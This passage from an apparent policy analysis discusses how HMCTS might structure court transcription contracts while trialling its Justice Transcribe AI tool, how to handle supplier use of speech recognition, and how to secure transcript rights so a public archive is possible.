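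A short extension might be the best outcome for the study. If HMCTS signs three-year contracts before it knows the results, it could commit itself to paying for typing it no longer needs. It could reduce that risk by promising suppliers no minimum amount of work and asking for separate prices for typing, checking and redaction. It could then use Justice Transcribe for the first draft and still pay a supplier to correct and redact it.

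Suppliers can use speech recognition too. Under a fixed price per folio, a company that halves its typing time keeps the saving until the next competition. The ministry could let bidders use AI as long as they meet the 99.5% standard and tell HMCTS where they use it. HMCTS could then infer from their prices how much they expect the technology to save, and compare that with the savings from its own tool.

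Byrom wants the tender to include public access from the start, and said in March that consultation had to begin immediately for this to work. HMCTS would need the right to keep each transcript, reuse it and give it to others without paying the supplier again. If the next contracts leave out those rights, an archive may be delayed until those contracts expire, even if Justice Transcribe passes its test.
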